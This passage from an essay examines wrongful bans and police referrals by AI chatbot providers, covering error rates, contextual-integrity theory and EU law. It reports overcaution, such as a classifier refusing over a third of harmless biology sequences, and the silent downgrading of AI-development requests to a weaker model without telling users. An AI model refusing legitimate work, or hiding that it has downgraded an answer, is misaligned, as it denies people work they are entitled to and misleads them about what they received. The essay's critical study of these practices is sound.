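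The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that attackers are getting more help from AI, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. These explanations are hard to separate in any study of banned accounts, because which accounts are banned depends on what the company was looking for as well as what its users were doing.

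### What is missing from OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government requests and child-safety reports but none for bans, appeals or lifted bans. It links to separate data for the European Union. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it counts warnings as suspensions, and that when one piece of content leads to several actions, it counts each one separately. The suspension figures therefore overstate how many people lost access.

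OpenAI's European report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error, but it gives no error rate for bans. OpenAI reports that a new version of its moderation classifier did 42% better than the old one on an internal test. Without the old version's score, this figure doesn't show how often either version is wrong.

OpenAI reported "over 200" police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out, it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots, but it chose those stories, so they are little evidence about the other referrals.

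Unlike the ban figures, this count limits how many mistakes there could have been. If each referral concerned one person, OpenAI wrongly referred at most a little over 200 people that quarter. That would be far fewer than even the lowest figure for Anthropic's wrong bans, though each wrongful referral would be much more serious for the person concerned.

OpenAI apparently volunteered information to the police more often in three months than governments asked it for the content of users' data in six months. In the first half of 2026, it counted 146 government requests for such content and 28 emergency requests.

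OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027. It will cover July to December 2026, so it could explain these referrals. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples, a description of how its systems detect and investigate problems, and "relevant data". Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans, or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

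### Figures on child safety

Providers publish more detail about child abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and breaks most of them down by how it found the material. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 reports, or 84% of the total, and a classifier that looks for new material accounted for 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Hash matches are generally more reliable evidence of what an image shows than classifier results. Readers could judge the likely accuracy of the 11.4 million bans much better from a similar breakdown than from the total alone.

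Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives rare figures on how often flags are correct. Several companies tried OpenAI's new image classifier before its release in November. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

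The 72% at fal is close to a positive predictive value, but only for the classifier's highest-confidence flags, and its other flags are presumably less accurate. The one in four at invideo is harder to interpret, because a company may confirm a violation and respond with something milder than a ban. So these figures do not mean that 28% of the people flagged at fal were innocent, or that three-quarters of those flagged at invideo were.

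OpenAI also announced a sanction for which appeal figures would probably miss mistakes. When someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, the company will show a warning, remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. A wrongly paused user could easily regain access before anyone decided an appeal, and would no longer have the conversation that might show the mistake. OpenAI plans a similar measure for violence. According to Constantin, it may temporarily pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats for fixating on harm.

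### Known cases of mistaken suspension

Individual cases show how mistakes happen, though not how often. Many of the best-known ones did not begin with a misuse flag.

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who lost his Google account over medical photographs of his son. A nurse had asked for pictures of the toddler's swollen genitals before a video appointment. The father's phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse material, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The photographs were innocent because a parent had taken them for a doctor, and nothing in the images showed that. Any table of overturn rates would count his failed appeal as an upheld ban.

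OpenAI made a different kind of mistake on 5 June 2026. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's status messages, including its admission that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The affected services included Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI announced a full recovery within three hours, but it was still finding more affected users that evening and did not close the incident until the next morning. In these messages, OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had suspended. It also did not give a cause, so the suspensions may have had nothing to do with suspected misuse.

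The incident also shows how wrongful suspensions can be missing from appeal statistics. OpenAI restored the accounts centrally, so users did not have to win an appeal. Some may have lost an appeal before that. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply to one suspended user suggests that the appeal may have been processed before OpenAI's fix. However, the reply gives the wrong month for the incident, and nobody has confirmed what happened to that user.

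Later that month, more users complained on the forum. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a customer of three years describes being suspended on 25 June, four days after renewing a subscription, and receiving replies that appeared to be automated to every appeal. OpenAI's European report for 2024 said that a person reviews appeals against account terminations. The replies could have been standard messages sent after a person had reviewed the case, but the customer had no way to know.

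On 25 June, OpenAI acknowledged that a small number of users had incorrectly cancelled subscriptions (*Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription*, 2026). Losing a subscription is different from losing an account, so the complaints about bans that day remain unconfirmed.

A mistaken suspension by Google in November 2026 caused much more alarm. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that a developer named Noah lost a Google account while trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, the company's AI coding app. Millions of people saw his post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Gemini. Google restored the account within a day. It said that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" by systems that look for hijacked accounts, and had nothing to do with his use of AI. Google says it normally warns people who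 misuse Gemini or Antigravity first, and then disables only that service.

The explanation means this case is not evidence about misuse flagging, but it may not comfort users much, because the system still flagged an innocent person and locked him out of everything attached to the account.

The complaints from Russian passport holders about Claude are harder to classify. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on reporting by the news site Meduza, describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its service. The paying subscriber lost the account immediately after submitting a Russian passport for an identity check. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

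Anthropic's published rules do not make Russian citizenship a ground for suspension, and nobody has established that it was the cause. According to a message one user shared, supposedly from Anthropic, automated systems had found many signals of Usage Policy violations and staff had confirmed them. If the message is genuine, that suspension, at least, followed a flag of some kind. But the message did not describe the signals, so the user could not have known what to dispute in an appeal.

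### What a wrong ban costs

The harm a ban does depends heavily on what else the account controls. Developers who criticised Google said that they would lose a coding tool if Claude or Codex banned them, but that a Google ban can also take away their email, photographs and means of resetting other passwords. The father in San Francisco also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier, and the police investigator could not reach him to say he had been cleared.

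People also lose work and money. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), an OpenAI customer reports losing several days of study and personal projects. The subscriber in New Zealand used Claude for development work and had paid for another period two days before the suspension. Sharma describes another developer, Ed Andersen, who said that Google froze his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising account, which suspended his income from YouTube. His case shows how one suspension can lead to others when a single company runs several services, though it did not involve a misuse flag against an AI user.

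Harm to reputation depends on the accusation. A ban for using Claude in an unsupported country is embarrassing at worst, while a suspicion of child abuse can lead to a police visit. Such a suspicion may also spread between companies. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a program in which technology companies share signals about child exploitation. This should help catch offenders who move between services, but a mistaken signal could also lead other services to suspect an innocent person.

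Wrongful suspensions also harm people who haven't been banned. After Noah's post, several developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main Google accounts, and the programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again. The mistake they were reacting to had nothing to do with AI use, but their caution still hurt both them and Google.

None of this measures the total burden of false positives. If every user Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 lost one working day, the total would be about 190 working years using the lower figure of 42,000 wrong bans, and about 5,500 using the higher figure of 1.2 million. The one-day average is invented. Many users would have lost a free account they hardly used, and a few would have lost much more.

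### Who is wrongly flagged more often?

Anthropic does not break down its ban figures by occupation, language or country, so the evidence on this question is indirect. It is probably strongest for security researchers, because they do many of the same things as attackers. Guru and colleagues call some activities "dual-use" for this reason, and Anthropic runs its cybersecurity verification program partly so that defenders can continue this work. The program shows that Anthropic expects its safeguards to obstruct legitimate researchers, but not how many of them it has banned.

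Guru and colleagues also found that, among accounts they considered malicious, a user's technical skill, choice of tool and number of techniques were weak guides to how risky the account was. These signals are unlikely to be much better at distinguishing attackers from researchers.

The evidence on biologists covers refusals, not suspensions. In the *BioFirewall* tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless biological sequences it received. Biologists are therefore much more likely than most users to have legitimate requests blocked. If a provider counts blocked requests as signs of misuse, biologists will build up worse records than most users. Providers do not publish whether they count them.

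The evidence about language is older. OpenAI acknowledged in its European report for 2024 that the previous version of its moderation classifier had "limited support" for languages other than English. The new version did better in Spanish, German, Vietnamese, Chinese and several other languages than the old one did in English. OpenAI saw consistent improvement in 98% of the languages it tested, but the report names only ten, all of them widely spoken. Weak support for a language can make a model miss real misuse as well as flag innocent text, so speakers of less common languages may get more wrong flags, fewer flags of any kind, or both.

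Age estimation is another possible source of unequal errors. OpenAI estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as their behaviour, and Constantin reports that adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification company. Until they do, they get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Adults who have no identity document or do not want to share one may find this mistake harder to correct.

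Some people also find it much easier than others to get a wrongful ban lifted. Millions of people saw Noah's post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to help him. As Sharma observes, most people in his position have only the appeal form.

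## Does contextual integrity take account of error rates?

Suppose two users, the novelist and a man who means it, paste in similar monologues about attacking a railway station. The provider's scanner flags both conversations, and they go to a reviewer. The five elements are the same in each case: the provider sends a flagged conversation about one of its users to a member of staff, who will decide whether that user may be dangerous. If the norms of chatbot use allow one of these flows, they allow the other.

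Error rates are a difficulty for contextual integrity because an analyst who uses it judges types of information flow, and the type does not include whether a flag is correct or how often such flags are wrong. A scanner that wrongly flags one innocent user in ten produces the same type of flow as one that wrongly flags one in a million. The analyst can still take account of error when specifying the transmission principle or the information type, or when later evaluating interests and values.

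### A minimum probability

The condition under which information may pass can include a standard of evidence. Nissenbaum gives the example of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which a judge may authorise a search only if the police show "probable cause". Whether a search follows this norm depends on the evidence the police had beforehand, not on whether the owner turns out to be guilty.

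A norm for chatbots could likewise let a provider show a conversation to its staff only if the chance that the user is misusing the service is at least some minimum, *t*. If the provider knows nothing about a user except that its scanner flagged her, that chance is the scanner's positive predictive value (PPV). The hypothetical scanner for planned violence had a PPV of 0.9%, so if *t* were 10%, showing staff a conversation on the strength of a flag alone would break the norm, even if the flag was correct.

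A real scanner may give each conversation a score, so that some flags have better support than others. This helps less than one might expect. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their average over all flags equals the PPV, which limits how many of them can be high:

```
share of flags with a probability of at least t  ≤  PPV / t
```

This follows from Markov's inequality. If more than 9% of the flags had a probability of at least 10%, they alone would push the average above 0.9%. So with *t* at 10%, at least 91% of the flags break the norm, and with *t* at 50%, about 98% do. When the PPV is far below the minimum, most flows are violations however the scanner distributes its scores.

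*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) offers a precedent for adding a number to contextual integrity. It combines the theory with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The paper proposes that the context should guide the choice of ε, the parameter that controls the amount of noise, and uses the US Census Bureau as its case study. The comparison with misuse flagging is imperfect, because the bureau can choose ε directly, while a provider's PPV depends on a base rate that nobody knows and can only be estimated by checking a sample of flags.

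It is also doubtful that the norms of chatbot use already include a minimum probability. The emergency exception in American law requires only an honest belief, so an analyst would have to argue for a stricter standard. Even that standard would not limit the number of people harmed. The hypothetical fraud scanner, with a PPV of 98%, would meet almost any minimum while wrongly flagging 950 genuine customers. It would still meet the minimum if the provider ran it on a thousand times as many accounts and wrongly flagged 950,000.

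### False information about a person

A flag is also new information about a user. The provider inferred from the novelist's chapters that she might be dangerous. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which companies derive "higher-order" data, such as a risk of heart disease, from lower-order data, such as weight and exercise habits. She argues that the norms for the lower-order data do not automatically cover what companies derive from it. People who accept that Facebook knows who their friends are may be appalled that it can infer from this that they are gay. By the same reasoning, a user who lets a provider store her chapters has not agreed to let it hold a judgement about whether she is violent.

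None of the five elements of contextual integrity covers whether information is true. Nissenbaum's best-known examples are of correct inferences, such as a department store working out which customers are pregnant, where the complaint is that the company learned too much. When a misuse flag is wrong, the company attaches a false statement to the user that later readers may treat as fact, and it learns nothing about her intentions.

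Nissenbaum also holds that whether an information flow is appropriate does not depend on the statistical method behind an inference. She is responding to companies that defend a flow by saying their inference is sound. She still thinks accuracy matters, as her later work shows. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue that AI inferences about people need their own justification. They use the term *conceptual overfitting* for forcing a complex idea onto data that has little to do with it, as when researchers claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's Instagram photographs.

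Classification errors can arise in several ways. When the people who label training data disagree, developers usually go with the majority, and the resulting model can misclassify people whom the minority judged correctly. Errors can also compound when one inference rests on another. One study used a phone's motion sensor to infer that its owner was walking, and then inferred the owner's mood from the walk. Finally, someone must choose the cut-off that turns a probability into a label. A person with a score of 80% gets the label if the cut-off is 79% but not if it is 81%.

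A provider may similarly infer violent content from the novelist's words, violent intent from that content, and a risk rating for her account from that intent. If each inference were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. The charge of conceptual overfitting is stronger against a rating built from many loose signals about an account than against a scanner that reads a whole chapter together with its outline. The scanner at least relies on a person's words, which are relevant to what she intends.

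Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that nobody, themselves included, seems able to tell when an inference's accuracy score is high enough. Their account explains why the novelist has a complaint that a real bomber lacks, and it gives the provider a reason to justify its inferences, but it does not set a standard for how many false inferences are too many.

### Counting errors in the evaluation

Error rates fit most naturally into the second stage of the theory, where the analyst asks who gains and who loses from a practice. The innocent people it flags are among the losers. The analyst can count them, estimate what each one lost, and compare the total with the harm the practice prevents.

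Nissenbaum's 2019 article concludes by putting the burden on companies to prove that their computations do no harm, including "actuarial harms to the unlucky false positives and false negatives". The phrase comes from *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017), which opposes lifting restrictions on data collection and regulating only how data is used. Taken literally, her standard is impossible to meet, because reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. It makes more sense as a demand that companies measure both kinds of error and justify the balance between them.

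False positives also undermine the purposes of the setting. A user can avoid being flagged by an accurate scanner for bomb plots by not plotting a bombing, but if the scanner is inaccurate, she also has to avoid the subject, which makes the service less useful for writing and learning. This loss affects everyone who avoids the subject as well as the people the scanner flags.

However, the analyst may never reach the second stage. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure ends if a flow conforms to existing norms, so nobody would weigh the errors of a scanner that people had come to regard as normal. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law has the same weakness, because what it permits depends on what people have come to tolerate. The norms of chatbot use are still unsettled enough to require an evaluation, but that could change within a few years.

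### From single flows to the whole practice

Could an analyst approve a scanning system by approving each of its flows? The following argument says no.

1. Whether a flow follows the norms depends only on its five elements.
2. Two scanners can produce flows with the same five elements even though one harms far more innocent people than the other.
3. How many innocent people a practice harms can decide whether the practice is acceptable.
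4. So one scanner can be acceptable and the other unacceptable even though every flow from both follows the norms.
5. So showing that every flow follows the norms does not show that the practice is acceptable.

Adding a minimum probability to the transmission principle would somewhat weaken the case for premise 2, because a very inaccurate scanner's flows would fail a condition that an accurate scanner's flows met, and the two would no longer match. But premise 2 requires only one matching pair, and the fraud scanner provides one. Its flows have the same elements and the same PPV whether the provider runs it on a million accounts or a billion.

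Premise 3 is the weakest, because no single person suffers a million wrong flags. In the violence example, each innocent user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong flag, whether the provider has a thousand users or a billion. If that risk is acceptable to her, it is hard to see why it should be less acceptable because strangers face it too. Anyone who thinks harms to different people cannot be added together will reject the premise.

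The argument doesn't depend on adding up harms. Premise 3 could be limited to the claim that how *often* a practice harms innocent people can decide whether it is acceptable. A user who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong flag could reasonably refuse a 1 in 10 chance out of concern for herself alone. A single flow reveals neither the rate nor the total, so even someone who refuses to add up harms has to look beyond individual flows.

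The original premise is still needed for the stronger claim that a practice can be wrong because of its total harm, even when each person's risk is small. Some effects depend on the total. A police unit has limited staff, so a thousand mistaken referrals take time from real cases in a way that one does not. If enough historians learn to avoid a subject, their readers lose something too. These effects give the total some weight of its own, but they do not show that many trivial harms can outweigh a serious one.

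Nissenbaum reached a similar conclusion for a different, practical reason. She once believed that people could protect privacy "atomically", by examining information flows case by case, but gave this up as a general approach because there were too many flows to examine. The argument above would hold even if an analyst had time to inspect every flow, because inspection would not show which flags were mistaken.

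### A parallel in compositional harm

Other writers have noticed harms that no single flow reveals. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, define a *compositional privacy harm* by three conditions:

- Each step is lawful in itself.
- Each step is necessary, so that without it the information would not have reached the point where it did harm.
- The chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the information started, with a real effect on the person.

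Their everyday example is a secret that someone tells a friend. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the employer of the person who confided it. Each conversation may be ordinary, but together they pass the secret to someone who especially should not have it.

In a longer example, a cancer survivor lives in a country that lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. The insurer never has access to the chatbot, and she submits the form herself. Someone who reviewed the chatbot's memory and the insurer's software separately would probably find nothing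 wrong with either.

The novelist's case fits this pattern. Suppose she wants comments on a draft chapter, and the scanner flags it because it scores above the cut-off. A reviewer follows the guidelines and escalates it, and the police visit her because the company has sent them a credible-looking report. Each step is reasonable given what the previous one passed on, but the visit would not have happened if the process had stopped at any of them.

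The parallel does not hold for innocent users as a group. A compositional harm comes from a chain of different steps that affect one person, whereas the aggregate false-positive burden comes from similar mistakes that affect many unconnected people. Removing one step from the chain prevents the whole harm, but correcting one wrong flag removes only that mistake's share of the burden. An investigator can find a compositional harm by reconstructing the chain, but has to sample many cases to estimate an error rate.

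KC and colleagues contrast composition with cumulative risk, in which each step adds some danger that a careful reviewer could see and correct. The burden of false positives doesn't fit this description either, because each wrong flag does its own harm, but a reviewer who mistakes it for a correct one sees nothing to correct.

### A criterion for error

Cheon and colleagues come close to a rule about error when they require human review of police referrals, partly because software makes mistakes. They also warn that if companies mistake fiction, jokes or venting for threats, innocent people may be investigated. They suggest that companies publish the facts that lead to a referral, which they think may reduce both mistaken referrals and missed attacks.

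Yet none of the eight criteria sets an error rate. A company would meet the requirement for human review whether its reviewers upheld 1% of wrong flags or 10%. The omission probably comes from the older settings that Cheon and colleagues drew on. The rules for therapists and email providers concern the disclosure of a particular case, so the test is whether the belief behind it was honest or had a basis in fact. Error rates matter much more when somebody searches millions of conversations for cases to disclose.

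A ninth criterion might ask:

- Has the company rechecked a random sample of its decisions at each stage, including ones that nobody contested?
- Has it published the share of those decisions that were correct, and an estimate of how many innocent users it wrongly flagged, sanctioned or referred?
- Do both figures fall within limits that it announced in advance?

Both limits are necessary. A minimum share of correct decisions would not limit how many genuine customers a fraud scanner flags. A maximum false-positive rate of 0.1% would still allow the violence scanner, even though nearly all its flags were wrong. The limits should also be stricter at later stages, because a police visit does more harm than a brief look by a reviewer. Even if 95% of referrals had to be correct, a company that made 200 referrals in a quarter could still get ten wrong.

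In Cheon and colleagues' scheme, publishing the figures could be a required criterion, and staying within the limits could be a presumptive one. A company might then exceed its limits during a wave of real attacks if it had published an exception for this beforehand.

The hardest part would be judging which decisions were correct. A second reviewer can check whether an image shows abuse. But if the police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also warn that the people who produce accuracy figures often benefit from good ones, and that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. A provider could raise its share of correct flags by flagging only blatant cases, while missing more attackers who choose their words carefully.

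### Is a wrongful ban a privacy wrong?

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that mistaken bans have much to do with privacy. When a provider bans the novelist by mistake, nobody outside the company learns anything about her, and inside it, her chapters go to the same staff as a real bomber's messages would. She objects to losing her account for something she did not do. She would have the same complaint if a clerk had mistyped an account number, and nobody would call that a violation of privacy. On this view, a wrongful ban is unfair treatment, and contextual integrity needs a separate principle of fair procedure to address it.

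In *Rethinking Privacy*, Simon treats the risk that surveillance will lead to mistaken conclusions and harm innocent people as one of the slippery-slope arguments against it. He replies that people could make such arguments against virtually any kind of law enforcement.

The objection applies mainly to the ban. A wrong flag that leads to human review exposes the novelist's unpublished chapters to a stranger, and a wrong referral exposes them to the police. In both cases she loses privacy even if she keeps her account, and nobody becomes safer.

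One reply about bans draws on *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011), which recognises two main kinds of privacy harm. One is the unwanted feeling of being watched, and the other is the "unanticipated or coerced use of information concerning a person against that person". A ban uses the novelist's writing against her, which she probably did not expect when she asked for comments on a chapter. But the provider could answer that it had warned her in its terms. Calo's definition also covers a correctly banned offender who did not expect the ban, so it does not explain why mistaken bans are worse.

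A better reply is that the clerk's mistake could happen at a company that never read its users' messages, whereas the novelist was banned because the provider scanned her private writing and drew a conclusion from it. Bans like hers are a predictable result of using conversations for this purpose, so any evaluation of whether that use is legitimate should include them. Nissenbaum already allows for them among the ethical and political values. She notes that early critics of computerised records feared not only damage to people's prospects but also that those who held the records might act against people "unfairly and unjustly".

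This answers only part of the objection. An analyst can consider fairness within the theory, but the theory does not specify how much evidence a ban needs or whether the user should have a hearing first. The analyst has to take those standards from law or moral philosophy, much as Kumar and colleagues used research on insurance pricing to judge Fitbits. So the critic is right that the theory needs a principle of fair procedure, though the analyst can apply that principle as part of the evaluation.

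Simon's point that mistakes occur in all law enforcement also helps the novelist, because those mistakes are a large part of why police need warrants and prosecutors have to prove their case in court. A provider that bans someone on suspicion faces no comparable test. Nissenbaum would put the burden of proof on the provider, and providers have not met it as long as they do not publish how often they flag or ban innocent users.

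## Do consent, notice and appeal justify flagging to each user?

If the novelist complains about her ban, the provider can answer that she agreed to the terms, that a private company may choose its customers, that the rules were public, and that she can appeal. The provider could say all of this without mentioning any other user.

### Agreement to the terms

Adults often accept a small risk in return for something they want. The novelist wanted help with her book, and the provider warned her in its terms that it scans chats and may close an account on suspicion. The scanning also benefits her by making it harder for scammers to use the same service against her. If she objected to those terms, she could have written the book without a chatbot.

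This argument shows that the provider did not spy on her in secret, which matters, but it is much weaker as a justification for mistakes. A patient who consents to an operation usually hears how often it goes wrong. The novelist does not know whether her yearly risk of a wrongful ban is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, so she cannot have weighed it. The provider could also lower its threshold next month and flag ten times as many innocent users without changing the terms she accepted.

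A defender might argue instead that a reasonable user would have agreed if she had known the figures. This argument is better, but it depends on the figures, and it no longer relies on anything the actual user did.

### The right to refuse service

A ban should need less proof than a criminal conviction because it ends a contract and doesn't send anyone to prison. Similarly, a café owner doesn't need to hold a trial before asking a customer he suspects of stealing to leave. If a provider had to prove guilt first, dangerous users would stay online while it gathered the proof. If it banned too many good customers, it would lose their business to its rivals.

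The legal scholar Evelyn Douek often hears a version of this argument about social media. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), she recalls law professors asking why private companies should be accountable to anyone but the market. She replies that Facebook and Twitter make more decisions about speech in a minute than a government makes in a year, and the public has an interest in decisions on that scale. Her reply applies less well to chatbots, since a banned user can still speak in public. But people who lose access to a chatbot can lose their work, and private businesses already have to follow safety rules.

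The argument also has limits. The café owner's right to turn a customer away does not include a right to read his diary first or give his name to the police. Competition only discourages carelessness if customers can compare error rates, which providers don't publish. Switching to a rival may not help either, because two companies that train their classifiers on similar data may both ban the same novelist.

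### Notice and the silent downgrade

Published rules let people avoid breaking them, and they make it harder for a company to invent an offence afterwards. A user who sells forged passports through a chatbot has little basis for complaining that he wasn't warned.

This does little for innocent users, who were flagged even though they followed the rules. The novelist could study the policy on violence closely and still not know which sentence would set off the scanner. A different kind of notice would help her, in which the provider tells her that it has acted against her and why.

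When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told the public that the model would downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, but it did not tell users when this happened to them. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document. A researcher building an AI system could so get answers from a less capable model without knowing it.

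AI researchers objected, and the day after the release Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction.

Telling users about a downgrade helps them judge and respond to the answer they get. A researcher who knows that a weaker model answered won't mistake its poor answer for the best the new model can do, and can rephrase the request, complain or go elsewhere. Notice also helps outsiders study the system. Nobody can appeal a downgrade they don't know about, so a silent system would receive no appeals however many mistakes it made. Users who can see downgrades can compare cases and perhaps notice that the classifier keeps misclassifying the same kind of harmless request.

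Secrecy has an advantage too, because people trying to evade a classifier can learn from each visible refusal what to avoid. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips, and such users would presumably probe the classifier this way. The company decided it could accept this disadvantage of visible refusals.

But the change did not make the classifier more accurate. Anthropic said the safeguards did not affect "the vast majority" of coding and machine-learning work, which leaves open how many of the affected requests were legitimate.

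### The right to appeal

Every system makes mistakes, so it may be fairer to judge a provider by how it corrects them. If the novelist shows the provider her manuscript and it restores her account the next morning, the mistake has done her very little harm.

This is the only one of the four answers that offers the novelist a remedy, though few banned users appeal. Unless the provider learns from her case, the same scanner will check her restored account and may flag her next chapter too.

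Appeals also give a distorted picture of a system's errors. In the interview with Hendrix, Douek cites a report from the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions. The Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. The imbalance must be greater with chatbots, because someone whom a user is secretly planning to attack has no decision to appeal.

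### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European law turns some of these answers into duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts certain automated decisions in Article 22. It applies when three conditions hold:

- there is a decision about a person
- the decision rests solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects on that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

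A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, the company explained its methods only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

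The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence. It held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, people like OQ could not get an explanation of their score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank would not be able to. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

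A misuse flag resembles the score, and the reviewer resembles the bank. If reviewers uphold almost every flag, a banned user could argue that the scanner effectively made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the ruling depended on a factual finding about how closely the bank followed the scores. The novelist would therefore need to know how often reviewers overrule the scanner, and only the provider has that figure. Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that reviewers defer to the scanner, because careful reviewers would also uphold nearly every flag if nearly every flag were correct.

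OQ's case is an imperfect comparison because it involved two companies, each of which could say the other was responsible, whereas a chatbot provider usually runs both the scan and the review. A court would also have to decide whether losing a chatbot account affects someone as significantly as being refused a loan. It might for a developer whose business depends on the account, but probably not for someone who opened a free account last week.

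Article 22 also restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which could matter more for chatbots because chats contain so much of it. Even a permitted automated decision may not be based on information such as a person's health, sex life or political opinions without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In either case, the company must also have suitable safeguards. A provider that let software ban users because of what they wrote about their depression or their politics would need a much better legal basis than a clause in its terms.

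The GDPR's preamble also calls on companies that profile people to use appropriate statistical methods and to minimise the risk of errors. The CJEU treated this as one of the safeguards that a national law must contain if it authorises automated decisions. Letting users appeal individual decisions would not satisfy that duty, which requires the company to make fewer mistakes in the first place.

The European Commission has proposed to weaken Article 22. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' first compromise draft did not include this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member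 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains the law for now.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with bans. Its duties depend on the type of service:

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Describe moderation rules and tools in the terms, and enforce the rules proportionately (Article 14) | All online intermediaries |
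| Publish yearly figures, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools (Article 15) | All online intermediaries except small companies |
| Give users reasons for a restriction, and say whether software was involved (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store what users provide |
| Run a free complaints system in which software alone may not decide (Article 20) | Online platforms, which also spread that material to the public, except small companies |
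| Engage with an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding (Article 21) | The same platforms |
| Assess and reduce risks to society, and pay for independent audits (Articles 34, 35 and 37) | Very large platforms and search engines |

Under these duties the novelist could learn why she lost her account, complain to a person, and take the dispute outside the company. The Act also requires information about how often the tools are wrong, which none of the four answers includes. But Article 15 does not define "rate of error", so a provider could choose the measure that makes its tools look most accurate.

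It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots, because private chats don't fit neatly into categories written for websites. Anthropic accepts only that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Features that let users publish or share chats seem most likely to count as hosting or as a platform.

ChatGPT's position became somewhat clearer on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is still unclear whether the Commission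 will ever designate the chat function separately, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment.

The duties to handle complaints and engage with outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, and a search engine is not automatically one. So the designation could oblige OpenAI to study whether wrongful bans threaten fundamental rights in general, without giving the novelist a new right to contest her own ban.

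### Thin duties in the United States

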